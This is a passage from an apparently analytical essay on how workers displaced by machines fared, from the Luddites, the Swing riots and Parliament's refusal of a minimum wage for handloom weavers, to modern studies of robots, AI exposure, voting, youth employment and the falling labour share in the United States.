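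In December 1813, one MP argued that the *Frame Breakers' Bill* was unnecessary because the disturbances had ceased. Soldiers and hangings probably helped end them. But trade with Europe was recovering as Napoleon retreated, and the 1813 harvest was good, so the attacks might have died down anyway.

The government treated political protest in much the same way. At Peterloo in 1819, cavalry killed perhaps 18 people, and within months Parliament had restricted public meetings and taxed cheap political newspapers. After the Swing riots, the courts passed 252 death sentences, according to Caprettini and Voth. The authorities carried out 19 and commuted the rest, mostly to transportation. About 480 people were transported to Australia, and more than 600 went to prison.

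### The end of the old protections

The cotton weavers had first asked for a minimum wage. In May 1808 George Rose, a government minister, moved to bring in a bill to set one. According to Hansard, he said he was acting because the weavers had asked and their employers agreed, not because he thought it a good idea.

Almost every other speaker opposed Rose. Davies Giddy argued that high wages had drawn too many people into weaving and that a legal minimum would draw in more. The Chancellor of the Exchequer said a legal minimum would create no extra work and employers would keep only the best weavers. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer, blamed the loss of foreign markets during the war. Rose withdrew the motion, and a year later, according to Hansard, he called a minimum wage "totally inadmissible". Parliament's attitude had hardened since 1795. *The Industrial Revolution* notes that the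 opposition leader Charles James Fox gave a minimum-wage bill a sympathetic hearing that year.

Giddy had identified a real problem, since people kept joining the trade even as its pay collapsed. But MPs rejected other remedies as well as the minimum wage. In 1811 a committee considered petitions from weavers and other workers in Manchester, Bolton and Scotland. In its report, in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers*, the committee rejected any limit on labour-saving machines, arguing that people could once have made the same objections to the loom itself. It also ruled out interfering with wages, and objected most strongly to giving the weavers public money, because this would create expectations "unbounded in extent".

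Workers still had some protections in law. An Act of 1563 let magistrates set wages and required people to serve a seven-year apprenticeship before working in many trades. In 1812 weavers around Glasgow got magistrates to approve a list of fair rates. Employers refused to pay these rates, the weavers went on strike, and the authorities jailed the strike's leaders. Parliament repealed the wage rules in 1813 and the apprenticeship rules in 1814.

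These repeals came during and just after the worst of the Luddite attacks. Parliament showed no sign in those years that fear of unrest had made it more generous.

### Poor relief

Parish relief dated from the time of Elizabeth I. From the 1790s many parishes in southern England also used it to top up low wages, often by an amount that depended on the price of bread and the size of the family. This kept many farm labourers fed when threshing work disappeared. It also let farmers pay less, since the parish made up part of the difference.

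The Swing riots helped discredit this system of poor relief. A royal commission asked parishes what had caused the riots. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) reports that the commission attributed 300 of 410 cases to low wages and unemployment, and the other 110 to agitators or beer shops. The same commission recommended making relief harder to get.

The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into unions under a central board. The board aimed to stop helping able-bodied people at home and instead offer them a place in a workhouse, where conditions would be worse than those of the poorest labourer outside. Spending on relief fell from about £6.3 million in 1834 to about £4 million in 1837, partly because bread was cheap. Many unions, especially in the industrial north, went on helping people at home. People there fiercely opposed the new law, and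 many of its opponents later became Chartists.

The new board also encouraged unemployed farm labourers to move to manufacturing districts, which it said were short of workers. In a debate on the *Poor Law Commissioners*, the MP Charles Hindley complained that the board should first have read what Parliament's committee had found about the handloom weavers who already lived there. The board was encouraging displaced farm workers to compete for jobs in the same districts as displaced weavers.

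### The reforms and their sponsors

Five later measures did improve the position of at least some workers.

| Reform | What changed | Leading sponsors and their motives |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the Combination Acts, 1824–25 | Workers could combine over pay and hours, but not obstruct or intimidate others | Joseph Hume, a radical MP, and Francis Place, a tailor who expected unions to fade once they were legal |
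| Reform Act, 1832 | New seats for industrial towns; votes for borough householders with property worth £10 a year and for £50 renters in the counties | Whig leaders, who expected property owners to support them |
| Factory Act, 1833 | No children under nine in most textile mills; a nine-hour day for those under 13; government inspectors | The government, which wanted to head off a ten-hour day for adults |
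| Repeal of the Corn Laws, 1846 | An end to high duties on imported grain | Manufacturers, who wanted export markets and cheaper food, and a prime minister facing famine in Ireland |
| Ten Hours Act, 1847 | A ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills | John Fielden, a mill owner, with support from many landowners |

The factory laws owed the most to the campaigns of mill workers, who had organised for shorter hours for years. But the workers had powerful allies from the start. Peel, the manufacturer who opposed the weavers' minimum wage in 1808, also promoted the early factory bills. Hansard records that in 1818 he presented a petition from Stockport in favour of one, signed by seven master manufacturers and thirteen clergymen. Some landowners who voted for the 1847 Act were also glad to annoy the manufacturers who had just defeated them over the Corn Laws.

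These laws did little for people whom machines had displaced, such as handloom weavers, who could still work sixteen hours a day at home. The laws shortened the working day for some machine operators. According to Hansard, a speaker recalled in 1836 that the Commons had rejected an earlier attempt to limit adults' hours as well.

The right to form a union did little for the weavers either. One MP pointed out in 1835 that they could now combine as much as they liked. But if they struck, newcomers could easily take their work. Stronger unions hurt the weavers in one respect, by keeping them out of better-paid trades.

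### Did the Swing riots help to pass the Reform Act?

The best statistical evidence that unrest produced reform comes from Aidt and Franck's study of the 1831 election. They test the theory that a ruling class shares power when it fears revolution. It could break a promise of higher wages or more relief once the danger had passed, so it instead widens the right to vote, which is much harder to take back.

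The test is possible because Britain held one general election just before the riots spread, in July to September 1830, and another after they had ended, in April to June 1831. In between, the Commons approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, called the second election to get a bigger majority. The Whigs and a few Radicals supported the bill, and nearly all Tories opposed it. Most constituencies were small market towns, so many voters lived close to the riots, although hardly any rioters could vote.

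Aidt and Franck counted an average of 9.5 riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, though 35 had none. They compared constituencies that were alike in their earlier support for the Whigs and for reform, the influence of local patrons, occupations and population. Each extra riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by Whigs and Radicals.

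That share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of the increase, but their figures imply about a third. An average of 9.5 riots, at 0.47 points each, accounts for 4.5 of the 13.7 points. They seem to have used the 5.2-point gap between constituencies with many riots and those with few, but that is still less than two-fifths of the increase.

The estimated effect was larger when each constituency with at least two riots was compared with a similar one that had one or none. The Whigs and Radicals did about 14 points better in the constituencies with more riots, enough to explain roughly three-quarters of the national rise.

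Riots might still have been more common in places that were turning towards or away from the Whigs for other reasons. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck used an instrumental variable, as Caprettini and Voth did with clay soil. The riots spread along the roads from Kent, so places further away had fewer of them. Aidt and Franck measured how many days it took to walk from Sevenoaks, in Kent, to each constituency. With their other variables held constant, each extra day's walk went with:

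- about 1.03 fewer riots
- a Whig and Radical share 2.60 points lower
- an implied effect of 2.60 ÷ 1.03 = about 2.5 points per riot, if distance affected votes only through riots

Several checks support these findings. Neither the number of riots nor the distance from Sevenoaks predicted the election results in 1830, before the riots had spread. The number of riots also did not predict the results in 1826 or 1835. Riots more than 50 kilometres away had no clear effect, as one would expect if voters were reacting to what they had seen themselves.

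The larger estimate is still hard to believe. At 2.5 points each, 9.5 riots would have added 24 points to the Whig and Radical share. Without the riots, their share would have dropped from 43% to about 33% in an election about a popular reform.

Distance from Kent may also have affected votes in other ways. Aidt and Franck allow for links to London and the type of farming, but concede they can't rule out a regional shift in opinion between the two elections, which the 1830 results would not reflect. When they add latitude and longitude to the calculation, distance from Sevenoaks becomes a weak predictor of riots, though the effect of riots on votes remains statistically significant on a test designed for that problem.

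In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) argues that the large estimates arise because Aidt and Franck ignored differences in how constituencies responded to riots. He concludes that the historical evidence does not support the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill.

I think the riots probably won the reformers some seats but not the election, and the size of the Whig victory also supports this. In July 1831 the new House of Commons backed the bill by 136 votes. If the riots added 4.5 points to the Whig and Radical share, they won them about 22 of England's 489 seats. Giving those seats to the Tories would have cut the majority by about 44 votes. With the matching estimate, about 11 points on average, the cut would have been about 108 votes. Only the largest estimate implies a cut big enough to eliminate the majority.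 This assumes that MPs voted by party, and a narrow win might not have been enough to overcome the House of Lords.

It is also uncertain why voters near the riots moved towards the Whigs. They may have feared revolution, as Aidt and Franck believe, or they may have liked how the new Whig government crushed the riots. The evidence for the second explanation is mixed. Whigs did better in counties where the courts passed harsher sentences, but worse where the government had set up special courts to try rioters.

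Aidt and Franck are cautious about how much the election explains, because the Whig leaders already wanted reform before the riots and the bill still faced several other obstacles. The Lords rejected it in autumn 1831. It passed in June 1832, after protests in the industrial towns and after the king promised to create new lords if necessary. Middle-class reformers supported the protests and helped organise them.

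*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) finds that peaceful agitation and mass support played an important role in the reform bill's one-vote win in March 1831. It also finds evidence of self-interest, since MPs were more likely to back the bill if their county stood to gain seats. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023) suggest that property owners had another motive to support reform, which gave taxpayers control of the money that paid for professional police forces. Country gentlemen had long opposed such forces because they would strengthen the Crown.

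The Act roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The farm labourers who had rioted did not get the vote.

### The weavers' bill of 1835

Parliament had known for years what was happening to the handloom weavers. In 1827 its Select Committee on Emigration, in a report reprinted as *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* (2017), described the move from hand looms to power looms as an important change, "in gradual but certain progress". Hansard records that the MP John Maxwell asked in 1834 for an inquiry into the distress of what he said were 500,000 weavers, a figure that included many who did not work in cotton. The Commons set up a committee and revived it the following year.

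In July 1835 Maxwell asked permission to bring in a bill, based on the committee's findings, that would have given local boards the power to set pay. According to Hansard's *Hand-loom Weavers*, he described a weaver whose weekly wages fell from 26 or 27 shillings in 1797 to five and a half in 1834, although he was working two more hours a day. His wages in 1834 bought less than a third as much flour as before. Of the committee's 67 members, 25 had voted on the report, approving it by 15 to 10.

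Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, asked the House not to allow the bill to be introduced. He said that a minimum wage would not remove any of the causes of distress that the committee had listed, which included machinery, heavy taxes and exports of British yarn. If Parliament set weavers' wages, he added, it would have to set everyone's. John Bowring, who had sat on the committee, thought that employers would evade the law by changing the length or width of the cloth, and that a starving weaver would take nine shillings if he couldn't find work at the legal ten.

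Bowring had some evidence from Spitalfields, where the law fixed silk weavers' wages until 1824. Weaving one kind of silk cost about five shillings there and little more than three in Manchester, and much of the trade had left Spitalfields before Parliament repealed the law.

The bill's supporters replied that some manufacturers wanted it, because rivals who cut pay were underselling them. One MP, who admitted that fixing wages was bad economics, pointed out that the Corn Laws already kept up the price of food. Another, William Gillon, reminded the House that it had voted £20 million to compensate slave owners. He offered to second a grant of the same amount to the weavers.

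The opponents were probably right that higher piece rates alone would have moved work to power looms sooner, but that was no reason to refuse weavers compensation or help changing trades. Bowring himself suggested training weavers in design and hiring them in power-loom mills, but the government proposed no such plan.

The 1832 Reform Act had not made Parliament more sympathetic to the weavers. Both of Manchester's new MPs, Thomson and Mark Philips, spoke against the bill, as did Joseph Hume, who had led the campaign to legalise unions. Fielden, the MP for Oldham, another new constituency, supported the bill and later carried the Ten Hours Act through Parliament.

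The bill never became law. Hansard shows Fielden presenting another petition in December 1837, from weavers who said their distress was worse than in any earlier year. A royal commission whose members included the economist Nassau Senior reexamined the matter and in 1841 advised against regulating wages. By then many weavers had died or left the trade.

| Workers | Grievance | Later measure | Delay |
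|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton handloom weavers | Minimum-wage petitions, 1808 | No minimum wage; repeal of the Corn Laws, 1846 | 38 years |
| Cotton handloom weavers | No vote, 1808 | Votes for many working men in towns, 1867 | 59 years |
| Farm labourers | Lost threshing work and low pay, 1830 | Votes for many rural working men, 1884 | 54 years |
| Children in cotton mills | Long hours in large mills by the mid-1790s | Limits on hours with government inspectors, 1833 | About 40 years |

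The length of each delay depends on the start date chosen. A vote or slightly cheaper bread was a poor substitute for a lost trade. Of these groups, only the mill children got a law that dealt directly with their main complaint, and they worked at the new machines.

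## Does automation change votes and policy preferences today?

Unlike most of the British workers who lost their trades to machines during the industrial revolution, workers displaced by machines today can usually vote. Researchers have used election results and voter surveys to study how people reacted as industrial robots spread through factories from the 1990s. The evidence on AI is thinner and comes almost entirely from surveys, which often ask about job losses that haven't happened yet.

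### Robots and the 2016 US election

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) asked whether robots helped elect Donald Trump. For each local labour market in the mainland United States, they multiplied each industry's share of workers in 2011 by the number of robots per thousand workers that the industry added nationally by 2015. An area with many workers in robot-buying industries scored high even if its own factories had bought few robots. They compared these scores with the rise in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016, which averaged 5.9 percentage points across 3,108 counties.

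In a simple comparison between places, each extra robot per thousand workers was associated with 2.0 more points for Trump. The figure fell to 0.5 after Frey and colleagues controlled for education, race, unemployment, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states.

Their preferred estimate, 1.3, comes from an instrumental variable, the method Caprettini and Voth used with clay soil. They recalculated each area's score from its industries in 1980, so that recent local troubles could not affect it. The average score was 0.82, so on this estimate robots account for about 1.1 of the 5.9 points. A second instrument, based on robot adoption in Europe, is too weak to be useful. With all the controls, it gives 6.8 points, and the margin of error easily includes zero.

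Frey and colleagues also calculated who would have won if exposure to robots had grown 95% less. Their method multiplies the estimate by each county's exposure. The last column repeats the calculation with the smaller estimate of 0.5.

| State | Trump's actual lead, % of votes | Lead with 95% less robot growth (1.3 estimate) | Same, with the 0.5 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −3.75 | −1.4 |
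| Wisconsin | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.3 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.4 |

On the preferred estimate, Hillary Clinton would have won all three states and the presidency. But she would have won Pennsylvania by only 0.01 percentage points, and without it she would have had 258 electoral votes, short of the 270 she needed. On the smaller estimate, she would have gained only Michigan. Robots probably increased Trump's vote, but we can't tell from these estimates whether he would have lost without them.

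The effect is also large compared with the number of jobs lost. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that one extra robot in an American labour market eliminated about six jobs, a result that Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) cite in *We Were the Robots*. At that rate, one more robot per thousand workers would put about 0.6% of workers out of a job, yet it shifted 1.3% of the vote. Either the estimate is too high or many of the voters who reacted had not lost their own jobs. The second is quite possible, since the men who died after the attack on the Middleton power looms in 1812 included a baker and a joiner.

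### The radical right in Europe

County results can't show which people changed their votes. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig therefore used data on individual voters in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015 (*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, 2021).

The researchers estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before the robots came, using personal characteristics and the region's earlier pattern of employment. Current jobs would have been misleading, because a man who would once have worked in a car plant may now drive a van and so appear unaffected by robots. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adding robots.

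People more exposed to automation were more likely to vote for the radical right. Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked, puts the gap at 3.5 percentage points between someone a quarter of the way up the exposure scale and someone three-quarters of the way up. Average support for these parties was about 5%. If the two people were equally far from that average, their chances of voting for the radical right would be about 3% and 7%. The second figure is roughly double the first, but more than 90% of the more exposed group would still not have voted for the radical right.

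The link remained after Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status. Still, their measure depends partly on things like education, which affect votes in many other ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of robots completely. They told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that they had documented one process among many.

People in jobs at risk of automation tend to want more redistribution, so it is less obvious why these voters did not turn to the left. In 2019, Anelli and colleagues found no gain for left-wing parties, and possibly a loss for the mainstream left. They suggest that voters no longer believed promises of compensation from governments short of money, and that mainstream parties had come to offer similar economic policies. Automation had also shrunk the unions that used to connect factory workers with left-wing parties.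 The researchers suspect that the unions' decline matters a good deal, but they were still collecting data to test this when they spoke to PsyPost.

Other researchers did find some movement to the left. Owen (2020) used surveys from 1995 to 2016 and found that workers in routine jobs were more protectionist, favored redistribution more, and supported either left-wing or right-wing populist parties. The results may differ because the studies measure exposure differently. Owen classifies people by the jobs they have, while Anelli and colleagues try to include those who have already lost such jobs or never got one. Perhaps workers who still have routine jobs lean left more often than those who have lost them, though neither study tests this.

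### Did welfare spending soften the reaction?

Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, used 20 waves of an international survey to compare countries by their early-retirement benefits, public services and labour-market rules. Workers exposed to technological change were more likely to vote both for the mainstream left and for right-wing populists. Compensation made little difference, and where it had an effect, it increased both kinds of voting. This suggests that lost income was not the main grievance, since generous welfare states should then have had less of a backlash.

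*Did state responses to automation matter for voters?*, from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research body, reports her explanation that automation takes away both income and status. Losing income pushes people to the left, while losing status pushes them towards the populist right. Benefit payments replace some of the lost income but do not restore status.

This is plausible, but comparisons between countries are a weak test. Governments may have spent more where automation did more damage, which would hide any calming effect. There is also some evidence on the other side. *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article based on a survey of North Americans, cites the political economist Yotam Margalit, who found that under George W. Bush the governing party did better in counties where more of the laid-off workers qualified for retraining. Retraining can lead to another job,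 so it may do more for status than early retirement does. Caprettini and Voth's early result on poor relief and the Swing riots, which they left out of their published article, also suggests that generous support can reduce unrest.

### Why blame trade or immigrants?

Workers hurt by robots were voting for politicians who mostly blamed other things. Trump promised in 2016 to bring back factory and mining jobs but barely mentioned technology, and Europe's radical-right parties talked far more about immigration and foreign competition than about robots.

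One reason is that the causes of job loss are hard to tell apart. A stocking knitter in 1811 knew which frames made the cheap stockings and who owned them. A worker whose factory shrinks over ten years may have lost work to robots, imports or both. A young man the factory never hired has no specific machine to blame. Anelli and colleagues cite research by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik showing that people favour trade protection even when technology caused the job losses.

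Automation may also make people more hostile to outsiders. In an experiment that Anelli and colleagues describe, participants proposed laying off more immigrants when a company was bringing in labour-saving machines than when it was merely restructuring. *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that when the political scientist Nicole Wu told Americans that robots threatened jobs, Republicans became more hostile to immigrants and Democrats turned against trade.

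Many workers know that machines are partly to blame for job losses. In a 2014 survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 35% of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work but able to work gave replacement by technology as a reason, and 32% mentioned jobs going overseas. Some of those who blamed technology may have voted for tariffs because no candidate offered them anything better. It is also easier for a government to act against foreigners. *The Coming AI Backlash* points out that deporting people rarely requires a new law, while retraining workers takes legislation and a lot of money.

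The survey behind that article suggests that AI could produce the same mixture of demands. In November 2023 the researchers gave 6,000 Americans and Canadians short scenarios in which either AI or offshoring changed prices and jobs, and asked them to rate possible responses from 1 (strongly opposed) to 5 (strongly in favour). Retraining had the most support, at about 4.0, followed by regulation. Limits on immigration averaged 3.4 and limits on trade 3.2. Among Republicans, however, immigration limits were the most popular response, at 4.0, although they would not stop employers from using AI.

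### Can politicians stir people up about AI?

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About two-thirds already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64% of those who saw no political message wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation.

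The other respondents first read one of three statements by an imaginary politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs and support for AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, gave their reasons, and chose whether to sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. The table shows the difference in percentage points from respondents who read nothing.

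| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to mobilise, but only the optimistic and balanced statements had that effect. The pessimistic statement, which is the message an opponent of AI would use, persuaded more people that politicians should act but did not make them any more willing to sign.

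Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The gap probably overstates how insincere people were, because the polling company only allowed the link to appear at the end of the survey. The balanced petition got 52% of the signatures and the pessimistic one 36%.

The statements didn't have a lasting effect either. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. The statements also didn't clearly direct people towards particular policies, since support for redistribution rose slightly after all three, including the optimistic one.

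On average, the statements moved people away from the optimistic and pessimistic petitions and towards the balanced one. But they moved people who were not in work, education or training, and people in jobs with high AI exposure, away from the balanced petition and towards the other two. The average effect may therefore be a poor guide to how the people with most to lose respond. Exposure measures how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, not whether jobs are lost.

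Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Massimo Anelli and his co-authors showed workers a video of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, doing the core task they performed most often in their jobs. The video affected support for policies that restrict the technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

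### Who wants regulation?

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries and rose with age, education and income, but occupation made no significant difference. This suggests that fear for one's own job is not the main source of support, because if it were, people in threatened occupations should want regulation more than others.

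Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign that worry about jobs is widely shared. It could equally mean that people want regulation for other reasons. Their study compared people by occupation rather than by exposure to AI, so it might have missed a difference between, say, translators and other professionals.

They also showed people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and asked which they preferred. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave control to either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose safety-first proposals about 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44%. This 12-point gap was about four times as large as the preference for government control or for international rules. It was widest in Britain, Germany and the United States, smaller in India, and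 not statistically significant in China.

People preferred government control of AI in policing and warfare, but in the workplace they had no clear preference between control by government and control by the companies. People who want AI to be safe may therefore not want the state to decide how employers use it.

### What people would lose besides pay

The argument about status implies that replacing a worker's income may not be enough. Jacobs (2026) tested this in *What is Work For?* with a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at Oxford and at Google DeepMind, an AI company that supported the survey.

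He sorted workers by what they valued most about their jobs. A third mainly valued the work itself, 26% the pay and benefits, 23% the company of others and 17% the status. These proportions were similar for rich and poor workers, and for office and manual workers.

He then asked people whether they would give up their jobs for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising to 120%. Three-quarters would leave for their full salary or less, but a fifth refused even 120%. Refusals were more common among those who valued the work itself (23%) than those who worked for the money (14%). The choice was hypothetical, so people may have overstated their attachment, but their answers give some support to the idea that a payment would not fully compensate everyone. The handloom weavers who stayed at home on falling pay may have felt something similar, since mill work would have made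 them somebody's servant.

The link to populism is much weaker. People who thought AI was likely to take their jobs were no more likely than others to intend to vote for a right-wing or populist party, whatever they valued about work. They even took a slightly less negative view of AI's effect on politics. This is partly because many of them expected AI to be good for their industry. Among people who expected AI to replace their own job, about half of those who worked mainly for the work itself, for the company of others or for status thought AI would make work in their industry more plentiful, compared with only 23% of those who worked mainly for pay.

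People who expected AI to damage jobs across their industry had far more negative opinions. In Britain, they were also more likely to think the political and economic system was rigged. Jacobs stresses that these are correlations, and pessimistic people may expect the worst from both AI and politics. It still makes sense that the state of the whole industry would matter more than one's own job, because someone who loses a job in a growing industry can find another, as many Lancashire cotton spinners did during the weaving boom.

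### From worry to action

Worry about AI and jobs was already widespread in 2024, so worry alone can't be enough to make people act. The robot studies suggest that actual losses matter more. People who lived through the spread of robots changed their votes even though hardly any politicians were campaigning about robots. In Jacobs's survey, people who only expected to lose their jobs to AI did not lean towards populists, but that is little reassurance about how they would vote after losing them.

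The speed of the losses probably matters too. According to another IFOW research summary, on the decline of mid-level jobs, people who gradually lose social status become nostalgic and pessimistic rather than suddenly revolting against automation, and this can feed support for the populist right. The threshing machine was different because it took winter wages from neighbours who all knew one another and could walk to the barn where it stood. If AI mostly reduces hiring, its effects may look more like those of robots. Sudden layoffs at a large employer would be closer to the threshing machine, especially if the staff had a union.

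People also need a way to act on their anger. Voting is easy and secret, which may help explain why the effects of robots appear in election results and not in riots. But voters need a candidate who will address the issue. Battiston and colleagues argue that parties avoided AI because the public held moderate views and nobody knew who the long-term winners and losers would be. Large and obvious job losses would remove much of that uncertainty, and a party that then took up the issue would find many voters who already wanted intervention.

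Voters hurt by AI may not behave like those hurt by robots. Robots mainly displaced workers without degrees, especially men. AI can do parts of many office jobs, including non-routine ones, so it may hurt graduates, who live in different places and have different political loyalties. No one has yet measured how people vote after large-scale job losses to AI.

Surveys are probably most useful for showing which policies people would accept. Retraining, regulation and putting safety first are all popular before large losses. Surveys are much worse at predicting how many people will act, as the petitions showed, and they may not predict whom people will blame. Blame could have lasting political effects. *The Coming AI Backlash* cites research on European democracies by Alan Jacobs and Mark Kayser, which found that people who turn to far-right parties after an economic loss tend to stay with them.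 Help that arrives several years after layoffs may come too late to win those voters back.

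## Is AI displacing workers or holding down their pay?

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. In the United States, where most of the recent evidence comes from, the unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). But employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, probably in part because of AI. American pay has also fallen behind productivity, as British pay once did, though AI has probably had little to do with that yet.

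### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from the records of the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and measured how the number of workers in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

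Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

The gap opened because employers hired less. Young people in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Employment fell mostly in occupations where people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do tasks for them. It was flat or rising where people mainly used Claude to help with their own work, although newer data on Claude's use make this less clear.

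Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would have affected few jobs. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 21-point difference for those workers comes to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (0.21 × 0.57 × 0.10), and some who missed out on these jobs will have found others.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. They checked several other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth at firms with records going back to 2018.

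| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points (not statistically significant) |

Adjusting for education reduces the estimate most, but this is hard to interpret. AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect. But if the job market for young graduates worsened for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better.

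The pandemic also complicates the evidence. Employment of young people in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points in 2020 relative to the least exposed ones, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the 2020 gain, but that reversal was complete by November 2022, and the gap has kept widening for more than three years since.

The most serious doubt is whether the finding holds outside ADP's sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In a national census survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups grew by only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's data. The 2.2-point increase is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Government payroll records show a pattern similar to ADP's by age and industry, so ADP's gap is probably not a fluke, but the national effect may be much smaller.

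### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. But the cuts they blamed on AI rose 160% from a year earlier to 142,393, or 21% of the total, according to a Chinese news item on the same figures, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

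These are announced cuts, and some of the jobs will not go for years. In November employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI, more than sixteen times as many as in October. One company may account for most of that increase. Procter & Gamble said that month that it planned to use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, compared with 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more cuts than any other state.

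Employers also have a motive to blame AI, because it sounds better to investors than admitting they hired too many people. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, thinks large technology companies are doing this after over-hiring during the pandemic. An executive whose company had publicly blamed AI told him the cuts were really "right-sizing", according to 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. An employer who blames AI should be able to name the work that AI has changed, a sensible test that Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) attributes to Challenger and the data company Lightcast.

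The count also misses some displacement, because a company doesn't have to announce that it has stopped recruiting graduates. The gap in the ADP data arose because companies recruited less.

### Pay in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Among people who stayed at the same firm, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. This was true at all ages, and the difference was much smaller than the gap in employment. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so these figures may leave out some losses.

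Pay may be slow to adjust, or it may be rising in some jobs and falling in others. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that when a machine takes over the easy parts of a job, employers need fewer people but may pay them more, since the remaining work takes more expertise. If the machine takes over the expert parts, pay tends to fall.

Handloom weavers at first lost pay rather than jobs, because anyone with a loom could join the trade and accept a lower piece rate. A graduate can't get into a bank by offering to work for less, because the bank decides how many people to hire and at what salary. Young people shut out of jobs exposed to AI are more like the hand spinners, whose losses don't show up in wage statistics.

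### Productivity and the labour share

Recent figures for the American economy as a whole do resemble Engels' pause. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs*. An earlier release from the Bureau (2026) shows that real hourly pay, including benefits, was 0.1% lower in the second quarter than a year before. Hourly pay grew at a yearly rate of 2.9% in the third quarter, but inflation was 3.6% in September, so real pay probably didn't recover.

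The labour share has been falling for a long time, and two official measures are now at record lows.

- Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts the year on course to be the first below half since 1929. The figure comes from the Commerce Department, by way of Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).
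- Labour's share of business output was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000, as Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, points out.

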